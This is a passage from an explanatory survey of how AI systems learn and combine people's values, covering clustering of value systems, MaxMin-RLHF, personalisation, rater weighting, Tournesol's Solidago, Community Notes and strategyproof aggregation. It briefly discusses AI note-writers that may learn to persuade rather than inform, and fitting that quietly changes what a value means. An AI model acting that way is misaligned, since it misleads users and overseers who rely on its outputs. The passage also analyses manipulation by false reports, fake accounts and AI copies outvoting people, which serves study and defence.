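| Milo | barriers, crossings, open | open, crossings, barriers | barriers, open, crossings |
| Nora | barriers, crossings, open | open, crossings, barriers | open, crossings, barriers |
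| Omar | open, crossings, barriers | open, crossings, barriers | open, crossings, barriers |

Omar thinks the open street is the safest because he believes that drivers speed up between barriers. The best shared judgement of safety follows the other three and contradicts all of his answers, so coherence is 0.75 for safety, compared with 1 for freedom.

Suppose the shared judgements of barriers, crossings and the open street are 1, 0.3 and 0 for safety, and 0, 0.3 and 1 for freedom. A group with a weight of 0.8 on safety then matches all of Lena's choices and two of Milo's three. A group with a weight of 0.2 matches all of Nora's and Omar's. Representativeness is therefore 1 − (1/3)/4, or 0.92, and conciseness is 1, because the two groups disagree about every pair. With a single group, representativeness could not exceed 0.58. Adding a third group for Milo, with a weight of 0.6, would raise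 representativeness to 1 but lower conciseness to 0.33.

To balance the two measures, the 2025 method maximises conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness). The ratio is 12 for two groups. With three, nobody's choices are misrepresented, so the denominator is zero and the ratio has no limit. Real choices rarely fit perfectly, but the ratio used still determines when someone differs enough to get a separate value system, which is partly an ethical question.

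### Why fit the parts together

Milo's choices show why learning the judgements first can fail. The residents' answers place crossings somewhere between barriers and the open street on freedom, so a judgement of 0.7 would fit those answers as well as 0.3 does. But with 0.7, no weights fit Milo's choices. He prefers barriers to the open street, so his weight on safety must be above 0.5, but he also prefers the open street to crossings, which would require a weight below 0.5. A team that learned the judgements first could easily pick 0.7, and the team learning the weights would then be unable to fit his choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use these numbers in their own counterexample.

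Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' 2026 method for individual agents works in that order and treats the two tasks as independent. This is safe if the first stage determines how far apart the options are on each value, for example from numerical questionnaire ratings on a common scale. Rankings alone don't determine those distances.

The 2025 experiment used real choices by 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

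| Method | Groups | Overall choices matched | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements first, then weights | 1 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Joint fitting | 1 | 80.7% | 1.00 |
| Joint fitting | 3 | 84.5% | 1.00 |
| Joint fitting without the rising penalty | 1 | 89.5% | 0.83 |
| Reward model without values | 1 | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower |

Joint fitting gained 5.7 percentage points over the sequential method, more than the 3.8 points gained by dividing the travellers into three groups. But nobody had asked the travellers about time, cost or comfort, so the researchers derived those answers from the routes. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of comparisons where only one of these was better, the program's comfort judgement was unconstrained.

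The joint fit with one group put almost all the weight (0.99) on comfort, and the researchers suspect that the fitting changed what "comfort" meant. The function for comfort also received each route's time and cost as inputs, so "comfort" may have come to include whatever else predicted the choices. A coherence of 1 does not rule this out, because coherence covers only the comparisons for which the researchers had specified an answer. Joint fitting can therefore improve predictions by changing what a value means, and users of the model would find this hard to notice.

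The last row of the table also raises doubts about the groups. A single reward function for everyone matched 96.4 per cent of choices, so differences between people may explain little of what the one-group model got wrong. That score seems to come from the same choices the researchers used for fitting, so overfitting may account for part of it. Still, the groups' advantage could be partly due to compensating for a model of values that is too simple.

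Some evidence suggests that the groups are real. About 262 travellers mostly valued comfort, 88 mostly valued time, and 38 mostly valued cost. The fitting didn't use trip purpose, but business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group and only 9 per cent of the sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. However, the groups may be kinds of trip rather than kinds of person, since someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket when going shopping.

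The program always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, from 2 to 12, so it did not determine the number of groups either. The researchers' index was highest for two groups, but they preferred three because representativeness rose from 81.5 to 84.5 per cent.

### From single choices to behaviour

In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to systems that act over many steps. People compare whole sequences of actions, and a sequence's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores. Each group gets its own policy, trained to do well under that group's value weights.

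A reward function can rank all the sequences in the data correctly and still incorrectly score sequences that only a trained policy would produce. The program therefore alternates between learning values and learning to act. It acts on its current estimate of a group's values, has people compare the resulting sequences, updates the judgements, weights and groups, and retrains the policies.

The researchers tested this in two synthetic societies. One had 15 simulated agents with five value systems, who differed over how firefighters should balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The other had 28 agents with 14 value systems, who differed over how a car should balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort. They compared their method with the 2025 algorithm, with policies trained afterwards, and with PbMORL, which learns several rewards and a policy from comparisons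 but does not form groups by itself. Maximum utility loss measures how far the groups' policies fall short of the best known ones, and its scale differs between the two societies.

| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: utility loss | Car: representativeness | Car: utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithm | 0.915 | 46.7 | 0.771 | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 1.24 | 0.890 | 1.78 |
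| 2026 algorithm | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.908 | 1.52 |

In the firefighter society, the 2025 algorithm predicted choices almost as well as PbMORL, but its policies were far worse. Testing only the estimates would have missed this difference, which is good evidence for designing estimation with the later decisions in mind. The 2026 algorithm clearly outperformed PbMORL in the firefighter society but had only a small advantage in the car society, where PbMORL's policies covered the range of possible trade-offs slightly better. The 2026 algorithm also found only four to six groups among the car society's 14 value systems, so agents with different value systems had to share a policy.

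The experiment used far more answers than people could realistically give. The reported settings for the firefighters imply that each simulated agent compared about 88,000 pairs of sequences and gave three answers per pair. A person taking ten seconds per pair would need about 244 hours. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would require fewer questions.

### When people mean different things

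Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean, and they give medicine as an example of a field where this is realistic. The assumption held in both synthetic societies because all the agents were built to use the same judgements. In the Swiss study, the researchers wrote the value definitions themselves. So none of the three tests could show what happens to people who disagree about what the values mean.

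Suppose Omar cares about safety as much as Lena does, with a weight of 0.8. He judges the open street best for both safety and freedom, so he would choose it whatever his weights were. The program uses the majority's judgement of safety, so it can fit his choice only by giving him a low weight on safety. It then wrongly puts him in Nora's group, even though it predicts all his choices correctly.

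The error appears when the council proposes removing the speed limit from the open street. Everyone, including Omar, agrees that this would bring more freedom and more danger. Suppose everyone judges the new plan at −0.5 for safety and 1.5 for freedom. With the group's weights, the plan scores 1.1 and the open street 0.8, so the program counts Omar as a supporter. Under his own value system, the plan scores −0.1 and the open street 1.0, so he would rather keep the speed limit.

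Average coherence may not reveal this. If people like Omar made up 5 per cent of a society, coherence on safety would still be 0.95, about the level that the 2026 algorithm achieved for firefighters who all meant the same thing. The designers should instead calculate coherence for each person. Omar's coherence on safety is 0 while his neighbours' is 1, which random errors would be unlikely to produce. The data already contain the answers needed to detect people like him, and a model could then give them a separate judgement function.

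Adding up weighted judgements may be too simple even when everyone agrees on how the plans rank on each value. Suppose another resident, Petra, ranks crossings first because she wants some safety and some freedom. If barriers score 1 for safety and 0 for freedom, and the open street scores 0 and 1, then the two judgements of crossings must add up to more than 1 for any weights to fit Petra, and to less than 1 for any weights to fit Milo, who ranks crossings last. No shared judgements can therefore fit both, although Petra and Milo rank the plans the same way on safety and on freedom. More groups would not help, because the groups differ only in their weights.

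Using the direct questions also requires assuming that people can judge an option's safety separately from how much they like it. Someone who likes the open street may find reasons to call it safe, and their overall preference would then influence the data meant to define safety.

With shared judgements, averaging the weights can no longer overrule a unanimous verdict the way it did with Iris and Jack. But the model avoids that conflict only by assuming that people don't disagree in the way Iris and Jack did.

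### Groups of users in language models

The alternation between assigning people and fitting their preferences comes from work on language models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward model for each group of users and then train one language model for all of them. It maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]$$

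Here $r_u$ is the reward model of group *u*, and training adds the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This approach combines a method for finding groups with an egalitarian rule, but keeps them as separate stages.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. If developers fit a single reward model to everyone, its parameters differ from those that suit group *u* by at least

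$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* limits the size of the features that describe an answer. For two equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed error for one with 10 per cent of the population is nine times that for one with 90 per cent. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated users wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A model trained on one reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

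The result is a good argument for keeping the groups separate during estimation, but it doesn't establish that the egalitarian rule is right. When groups want incompatible things, any single language model, including one trained with the max-min rule, falls short of what is best for at least one of them.

Like any egalitarian rule, it also needs a common zero for rewards, which comparisons do not provide. And it protects a minority only if the fitting step identifies that minority as a separate group. If the minority's members end up in a larger group with different wishes, the rule protects that group's typical member instead.

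Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, start with a reward function for each person:

$$r_i(y)=\langle\psi(y),\theta_i\rangle$$

The shared function $\psi$ turns an answer into a short list of features, and $\theta_i$ contains person *i*'s weights on them. Fitting both together lets everyone's comparisons help determine the features, so each person's own comparisons only have to determine a few weights. The features resemble shared judgements but have no names, so nobody can ask Omar whether he agrees with feature 3. The model might represent his different understanding of safety with an extra feature, but the difference would be much harder to detect.

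When people give too few answers even for this, Park and colleagues learn one reward model per group. A group's model is less noisy than a model for each person, but it ignores differences within the group. For decisions that need a single model, they first estimate the individual rewards and then combine them with any of a family of rules that satisfy six conditions from social choice theory. Because combining the rewards is a separate step, the rule can be changed without repeating the estimation, whereas max-min training builds the egalitarian rule into the language model.

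Later work has also moved towards separate stages. *MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as unstable and computationally intensive, and instead combines language models after they have been trained for different preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* likewise keeps its democratic stages separate. The main benefit of joint fitting in these systems is that people's data help to interpret one another's. Designers can keep this benefit and still choose the group rule later.

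### One value system, several, or one each

A system that has estimated people's values may not need to combine them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a language model should adapt to each user. If 60 per cent of users prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will give direct answers to everyone. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because it helps the minority without making the majority worse off. The paper cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on a benchmark of personalised text tasks.

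The claim about the majority holds only if the system always correctly identifies which kind of user it is serving. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, the minority's chance of getting the style they want rises from 0 to 90 per cent, but the majority's falls from 100 to 90. The average still improves from 60 to 90 per cent, so personalisation is probably worthwhile. Gârbacea proposes letting users correct their profiles and having the system ask when it is uncertain, which would reduce the majority's loss.

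One objection is that people need shared standards to hold AI systems to account. Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalization", which lets systems adapt style, tone and level of detail freely, but adapt to people's views on sensitive topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to others must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea also accepts that personalised systems could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their present values, or learn enough about them to manipulate them.

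Personalisation within these limits still requires a good deal of aggregation. Ana and Ben cannot each have their own speed limit on the same street, and users who disagree about what counts as harm to others still need one rule. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, which is itself a way of reaching a group decision. Personalisation therefore removes the need for aggregation where an answer affects only the person who receives it, but elsewhere the disagreement shifts to which answers meet that condition.

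The Swiss travellers illustrate the choice. A route planner can use a separate value system for each person, although nine choices are not much to estimate one from. A railway that runs both fast, expensive trains and slow, cheap ones can plan for groups, and even the smallest group supplies about 340 choices. But if the railway can run only one timetable, it has to combine the groups, and the result depends on how it counts them:

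| Counting the three groups | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of travellers | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Equally | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Counting the groups equally more than doubles the weight on cost, because 38 travellers then have as much influence as 262. The joint fit with a single group gave cost almost no weight, though weights are only roughly comparable between fits because each fit learns its own judgement functions. A planner who received only the single-group value system would not know that some travellers care mainly about price. Passing on all three value systems and the group sizes would preserve this information until someone decides how to use it.

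## Estimating how much each person should count

The travellers' choices cannot determine how much each group should count in the railway's timetable. Yet some systems estimate each person's weight from data, such as how often a rater agrees with other raters or who vouches for an account. How to interpret such an estimate depends on why the designers want to weight people.

### Four grounds for a person weight

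The simplest approach is equal standing, where everyone affected by a decision counts the same and the designers only have to find out whom it affects. Designers can also weight people by their stake in the decision, as when Ben counted for 0.7 because he lives on the street and Ana only drives through it. They may weight by reliability, giving more influence to people who are more often right. A platform that anyone can join may also give less weight to accounts that could be fake, so that one person with a thousand accounts does not get a thousand votes.

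Accounts can have the same weight for different reasons. Suppose three accounts each have a weight of 0.5. One belongs to a resident whom the decision affects half as much as her neighbours, one belongs to a rater who often makes mistakes, and one has a 50% chance of being fake. An identity check would change the third weight to 0 or 1 but wouldn't help the designers set the other two. If the system stores only the final weight, nobody can tell which accounts to check.

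Weighting by stake can also count a person's stake twice. In the earlier example, A preferred X by 0.5 and B preferred Y by 1.2. If the rule adds utilities on a common scale, the sum already reflects B's larger stake, giving B 2.4 times as much influence as A. Multiplying each difference by the person's stake raises this to almost 6 times. But if the estimation team has normalised everyone's utilities to the same range, stake weights restore information that the normalisation removed. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to know how the estimation team scaled the utilities.

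### Who decides who counts

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three choices behind any system that follows society's views: whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Denying someone standing amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Baum argues that designers have to make these choices at the start and cannot leave them to the AI system, because even a vote on who may vote requires first deciding who can take part in it. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

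Designers can decide who has standing (whose interests count at all) without realizing it. A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants gives no standing to the people who breathe its fumes, and more data from the occupants would not correct this. Designers also have to decide who speaks for children, future generations and animals, since many of them cannot answer questions. Children under 15 alone make up about a quarter of the world's people.

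How people's values are measured can matter as much as how they are weighted. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to value speed if the car records her driving, but energy efficiency if it asks how she thinks she should drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the studies measured them in different ways.

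Two of the reasons Baum gives for consulting society support different weights. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, it is natural to weight them equally or by their stake. If crowds reach better answers, it makes sense to weight people by reliability, but "better" then needs a standard that does not come from the crowd. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that alignment methods tend to combine people's views to deal with both plural values and moral uncertainty, often implicitly. A designer who does this may never have decided whether raters are consulted because they are entitled to a say or because their judgments are evidence of the right answer.

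Even "one individual, one vote" needs a definition of an individual. Seth Baum thinks this rule might have helped with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce vulgarities from a vocal minority who interacted with it repeatedly. But if AI systems had standing, someone could copy one until the copies outvoted all humans. (GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, mentions fertility policy and genocide as other ways to change the make-up of society.) Giving each of a thousand copies a weight of one thousandth would keep copying from adding votes. The same weight would correct the count for a thousand fake accounts, because there is only one person behind them. But whether a thousand copies are one individual or a thousand is a moral question, and Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them just because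 they would win the vote.

He concludes that the case for basing an AI system's ethics on society's views is weak, since designers have to impose some of their own views anyway. That seems too strong because, as he accepts, consulting people can still reduce how much the designers impose. For example, a council makes an ethical choice when it gives every resident a vote on the speed limit, but the residents still decide what the limit is.

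### Inferring accuracy and answers together

When questions have correct answers, a system can estimate each rater's reliability without being told any of the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their model infers the true answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's answer to each question.
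2. It estimates how often each rater agrees with the current guesses.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who agree more often.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For yes-or-no questions, if a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, the weight of a rater with accuracy $p_i$ is the log odds of being right:

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

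A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. One rater of the first kind therefore outweighs five of the second, but not six. Someone who answers at random gets 0. A rater who agrees with the inferred answer only 10 per cent of the time gets about −2.2, so their "yes" counts as strong evidence for "no".

This makes sense for questions of fact. A rater who has misread the instructions and keeps pressing the wrong button is as informative as an accurate one, once the model reverses the answers. But a disagreement about values can produce the same pattern of answers. Suppose seven residents care most about freedom and three care most about safety, and the two sides have disagreed about most past plans. The model treats the larger side's usual answer as the truth, so it gives the seven an accuracy of 0.9 and the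 three an accuracy of 0.1. Three of the seven then support a new plan and four oppose it, while all three safety-minded residents support it.

| Method | For the plan | Against the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 6 | 4 | Accept |
| Log-odds weights | 6.6 | 15.4 | Reject |
| Log-odds weights, with negative ones set to zero | 6.6 | 8.8 | Reject |

The model assigns a probability of more than 99.9 per cent to "no" being the correct answer, and the safety-minded residents could have helped the plan only by voting against it. Setting negative weights to zero stops votes from being reversed, but three people's votes still count for nothing and the plan still fails.

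"Accuracy" here only measures how often a person agrees with the majority. The votes cannot show which side is right, because reversing every inferred answer and changing each accuracy from *p* to 1 − *p* fits them equally well, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account of a person's wants. Users of the model usually rule out the reversed solution by assuming that most raters do better than chance. That is reasonable for medical diagnoses, but for values it assumes that the majority is right. The model also treats raters' errors as independent, so it counts seven people with the same values as seven separate pieces of evidence.

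### Questions about both facts and values

Many questions are partly factual. Whether a comment is abusive depends on what a slang word means, which some raters know better than others, and on how much rudeness people should have to tolerate. Designers can test raters' knowledge with questions whose answers the designers know. They can test care, without comparing anyone with the majority, by asking the same question twice. If slips are independent, someone who repeats their answer 82 per cent of the time gives the answer they intend about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

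But when people are asked what they want, a careless answer is a reason to ask again, as with shrinkage, rather than to give them less weight. Iris and Jack's group could weight members' injury forecasts by past accuracy and still give each member an equal vote on the plan.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) make the weights an explicit choice. They train a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The user then chooses who should sit on the jury and in what proportions, and the system predicts the verdict of juries with that composition. In their evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Others can see and dispute this decision about whose views count, whereas a pooled model gives influence to whoever happened to do the labelling.

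The choice of jury also affects how much data estimation needs. If a group supplied 5 per cent of the annotators but gets 6 of the 12 seats, its predicted views count ten times as much as they would in a pooled average, and so do the errors in those predictions. A team that knows the jury's composition in advance can recruit more annotators from that group.

### Solidago

An open platform does not know who most of its users are. On Tournesol, anyone can compare two YouTube videos and indicate which one they would recommend more widely, and how strongly. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the process that turns these comparisons into public scores. It has six modules:

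1. Trust: users get full trust if they have an email address from an organisation that does not hand out addresses freely. They can then vouch for others.
2. Voting rights: each user gets a voting right of up to 1 on each video they have compared.
3. Individual scores: a model similar to Bradley-Terry turns each user's comparisons into scores, with an uncertainty in each direction.
4. Common scale: the system adjusts the scores so that it can compare different users' scores.
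5. Aggregation: a robust quantile combines the users' scores for each video.
6. Display: the system converts the results to a scale from −100 to 100.

The first two modules limit the influence of fake accounts. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them a trust of 0.13, while one who vouches for five gives each of them 0.08. Someone who vouches for a thousand fake accounts directly passes on less than 0.8 in total. Users nobody has vouched for also get voting rights, but their combined extra influence on a video cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trust of everyone who rated it. If ten fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, the limit is 3. Two newcomers would then get a full vote each, 30 would get 0.1 each, and 1,000 would get 0.003 each.

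A newcomer's voting right depends on how many others arrive, so a value of 0.003 is not an estimate of the chance that the newcomer is real. A thousand genuine newcomers lose almost all their influence because the system cannot distinguish them from one attacker. The rule accepts this partial loss of equal standing in order to make the system more secure.

To build the common scale, the system uses up to 100 of the most active users with a trust of at least 0.1 as a reference. If a user's scores for two videos differ by 2 and a reference user's scores for the same videos differ by 6, this suggests tripling the first user's scores. The system combines many such ratios while limiting the effect of outliers, then shifts each user's scores up or down to match. This method assumes that people who judged the same videos see roughly equal differences between those videos, so the common scale sets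 users' influence by convention and does not recover real differences in how strong their preferences are.

The aggregation module then finds the group score $\rho$ for each video:

$$\rho=\arg\min_m\left[\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_u w_u\,H(m;x_u,\Delta_u)\right]$$

Here $x_u$ is user *u*'s scaled score, $\Delta_u$ its uncertainty and $w_u$ the user's voting right. The function *H* penalises distance from the user's score, and the first term pulls the result towards zero. The slope of *H* is at most 1, so adding or removing one user's voting right on a video can change the video's score by at most $L\,w_u$, however extreme the user's opinion.

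Tournesol sets *L* to 0.1. Two users can therefore raise a score to at most 0.2, which appears as 19.6 on the public scale. A video needs a score of 20 before Tournesol recommends it, so a recommendation requires at least three users.

Uncertainty about a user's score reduces their influence further. A score 1 unit from the group score pulls on it at full strength when the uncertainty is 0, at 71 per cent when it is 1, and at 32 per cent when it is 3. Tournesol also halves the voting right of anyone who rates a video privately. A newcomer with a voting right of 0.1 who rates privately and has an uncertainty of 3 would therefore have 1.6 per cent of the maximum influence. That figure combines a safeguard against fake accounts, a penalty for ratings that outsiders cannot audit, and the effect of having little data about what the person thinks.

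### Favouring consensus

Hoang's earlier roadmap suggested using a quantile of people's scores, often the median, as the group's score. Tournesol aims for the 0.2 quantile, the score that a fifth of the voting rights fall below. If many users all give a video a score of 1, its group score is close to 1. If half give it 3 and half give it −1, the average is still 1, but the 0.2 quantile is −1. A quantile still takes differences in person weights into account, whereas the egalitarian rule makes them disappear.

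Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile for 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 people. The videos that fell furthest in the ranking were political or about divisive topics such as eating meat.

To reach the 0.2 quantile, scores below the group result must pull four times as hard as scores above it. The paper's formula reverses these strengths, which would give the 0.8 quantile, although the stated aim is clearly the 0.2 quantile. With the strengths corrected, each supporter could raise a score by only 0.025, so a video would need at least nine supporters to be recommended, rather than three. A team that set the limit on influence without knowing the quantile would not notice this difference.

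The tests of the whole process used simulated data. In one, 30 users rated 50 videos, and untrustworthy users scored them contrary to the preferences the others shared. A strict limit on influence made the scores more resistant to these users, while a looser one made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy. In another, users preferred to rate videos they liked, which reduced accuracy, especially when the scaling module could make only small adjustments. However, the listed settings for both tests use a median instead of the 0.2 quantile, and the simulation assumed that every user with a trusted email address was honest. Each module limits the damage an attacker can do, but Hoang and colleagues say they have no security guarantee for the whole process.

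Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By the time of the 2024 paper, Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11. Several active users welcomed the change, but the researchers did not collect feedback systematically. They also suspect that the contributors are far from representative, a problem that limiting fake accounts cannot fix.

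Solidago's designers built its modules to work together, but each module is fitted separately, and other researchers can replace them one at a time. The scoring module produces uncertainties because the aggregation module uses them, and voting rights cannot exceed 1 because the limit on influence is proportional to them.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) develops a new version of the scoring step that uses both ratings and comparisons. Three of the researchers also worked on Solidago. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose position it learns. In simulations with a fixed budget, using both kinds of answer worked better than either alone when the ranking of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated comparisons on them. The imaginary item also provides a neutral point, which comparisons lack, but Ana's neutral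 point may not be as good for her as Ben's is for him. The model does not change the voting rights. Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*, the page for the Solidago software, describes how new releases are published automatically, so the platform's current settings may differ from those in the 2024 paper.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began in 2021, takes the opposite approach and estimates raters' viewpoints and the quality of what they rate in one model. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The core model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

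$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a general average, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The model finds whatever dimension best explains users' disagreements, without anyone labelling them as left or right. It penalises large values of $i_n$ more heavily than large values of $f_u$ and $f_n$, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. In the published algorithm, a note generally needs an $i_n$ of about 0.4 to appear as helpful.

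Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1, $\mu$ is 0.2, and the raters are equally generous. All 80 find the first note helpful but none of the 20 do. The second note appeals to 70 per cent of each side. Leaving out the penalties, the model gives:

| | Share of all raters who approve | Helpfulness, $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| First note | 80% | 0.3 |
| Second note | 70% | 0.5 |

Only the second note appears. Each side has the same total influence, so each of the 20 counts four times as much as each of the 80. The model has in effect estimated a weight for each person, although its formula contains no such weights. A user's influence depends on who else rated the note, and it can be negative. If 60 per cent of raters with a viewpoint of 0.5 approve, 90 per cent of raters with a viewpoint of 1.5 approve, and there are no other raters, the model predicts 45 per cent approval at the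 neutral viewpoint of 0. If approval at 1.5 rises to 100 per cent, the prediction falls to 40 per cent, because a steeper rise in approval with viewpoint suggests that the note is more partisan.

This can be defended for notes meant to inform people on both sides, but requiring agreement across viewpoints keeps out true notes that one side refuses to accept. It also does not give people equal standing. A small group gains influence if it disagrees with a large one along the dimension the model has found, but not if it differs in some other way.

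The evidence on its effects is mostly encouraging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the posts. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only about an eighth over a post's whole lifetime, because much of the spread happens before the note appears. Hoang and colleagues cite reports that disinformation groups had infiltrated the system, and research that found the approval process too slow.

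In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes, while human ratings still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the AI writers on those ratings, but warns that they may learn to write notes that are persuasive rather than accurate. A writer trained to raise $i_n$ would learn to write whatever both sides approve of, including any mistakes they share. AI systems can also write notes faster than people can rate them. The penalty keeps a note's score close to zero when it has few ratings, so an accurate note may never appear.

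## False reports and the whole process

People who know how a system uses their answers may give false ones. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan et al., 2026) describes an example from the clothing company Zara, whose demand forecasts used shipment requests from store managers. The managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by answering falsely, whatever the others answer. Proofs of this property often cover only the aggregation rule and assume that it receives people's reports directly. In value learning, the rule receives estimates, and the way a system makes those estimates can keep the whole procedure from being strategyproof even if the rule is.

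### How an estimator can undo a median's guarantee

Suppose three people have to agree on how strict a content filter should be. They want settings of 0, 0.4 and 1, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. If the median, 0.4, is chosen, nobody gains by lying. For example, if the third person reports 2 instead of 1, the median is still 0.4.

Now suppose the system first averages each report with the group mean, a simple form of shrinkage, and then takes the median of the resulting estimates.

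| Third person's report | Group mean | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.47 | 0.23, 0.43, 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40, 0.60, 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 4.4 | 1.60 | 0.80, 1.00, 3.00 | 1.00 |

The third person's false report of 4.4 raises the group mean, which raises everyone's estimate, including the middle one, and gives the third person exactly the setting they want. Capping reports at 1 would prevent this, but the second person could still gain by reporting 0.35, which gives them exactly 0.4 instead of the 0.43 they get from an honest report.

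Each step looks sound by itself, since shrinkage often reduces error when people are honest and the median is strategyproof when it uses their reports directly. Instead of shrinking the reports, designers can add outside knowledge as fixed votes. If earlier surveys suggest a setting of 0.5, they can add two votes of 0.5 to the three reports. The median is then 0.5, and again nobody gains by lying, because the added votes do not depend on the reports.

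Even when everyone is honest, the median can have a larger squared error than the mean. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 1, the total squared error is about 25 for the mean and 49 for the median. Huang and colleagues prove that the median never has more than twice the squared error of the mean. They also study linear models with *d* coefficients, where each person reports one number and the model's inputs are public. Their strategyproof method has at most *d* + 1 times the smallest possible squared error, and they prove that no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller multiple.

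The method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, and it is strategyproof only if the weights do not depend on the reports. This excludes weights learned from how often people agree with one another, as in Dawid and Skene's model. With such weights, someone could gain influence by siding with the majority on questions they don't care about, then use it on one they do.

### Limiting each person's pull

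Some machine learning methods resemble the example with three people. They learn a model of each user and a shared model, and pull the two towards each other so that users with little data benefit from everyone else's. *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that a single user can arbitrarily manipulate common methods of this kind.

Their alternative, Licchavi, changes the penalty for the distance *z* between a user's model and the shared one. In each dimension, the penalty and the resulting pull on the shared model are

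$$w\sqrt{\delta^2+z^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{w\,z}{\sqrt{\delta^2+z^2}}$$

A user's pull never exceeds *w*, however extreme their answers. $\delta$ shrinks as a user answers more questions, so users with little data have a weaker pull. If the data on each dimension can be fitted separately, Licchavi is strategyproof, up to a small error, for users who answer enough questions. Farhadkhani and colleagues found no guarantee for the general case.

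### Manipulating a system trained on comparisons

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who want to influence the finished system. Each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and a dishonest annotator compares answers using weights other than their own.

In one of their examples, two annotators compare answers with two features, such as detail and warmth. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

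| | Detail | Warmth | First annotator's utility | Second annotator's utility | Utility the first pretends to have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, a utilitarian system gives A, whose total is 1, against 0.75 for B. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system gives B. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

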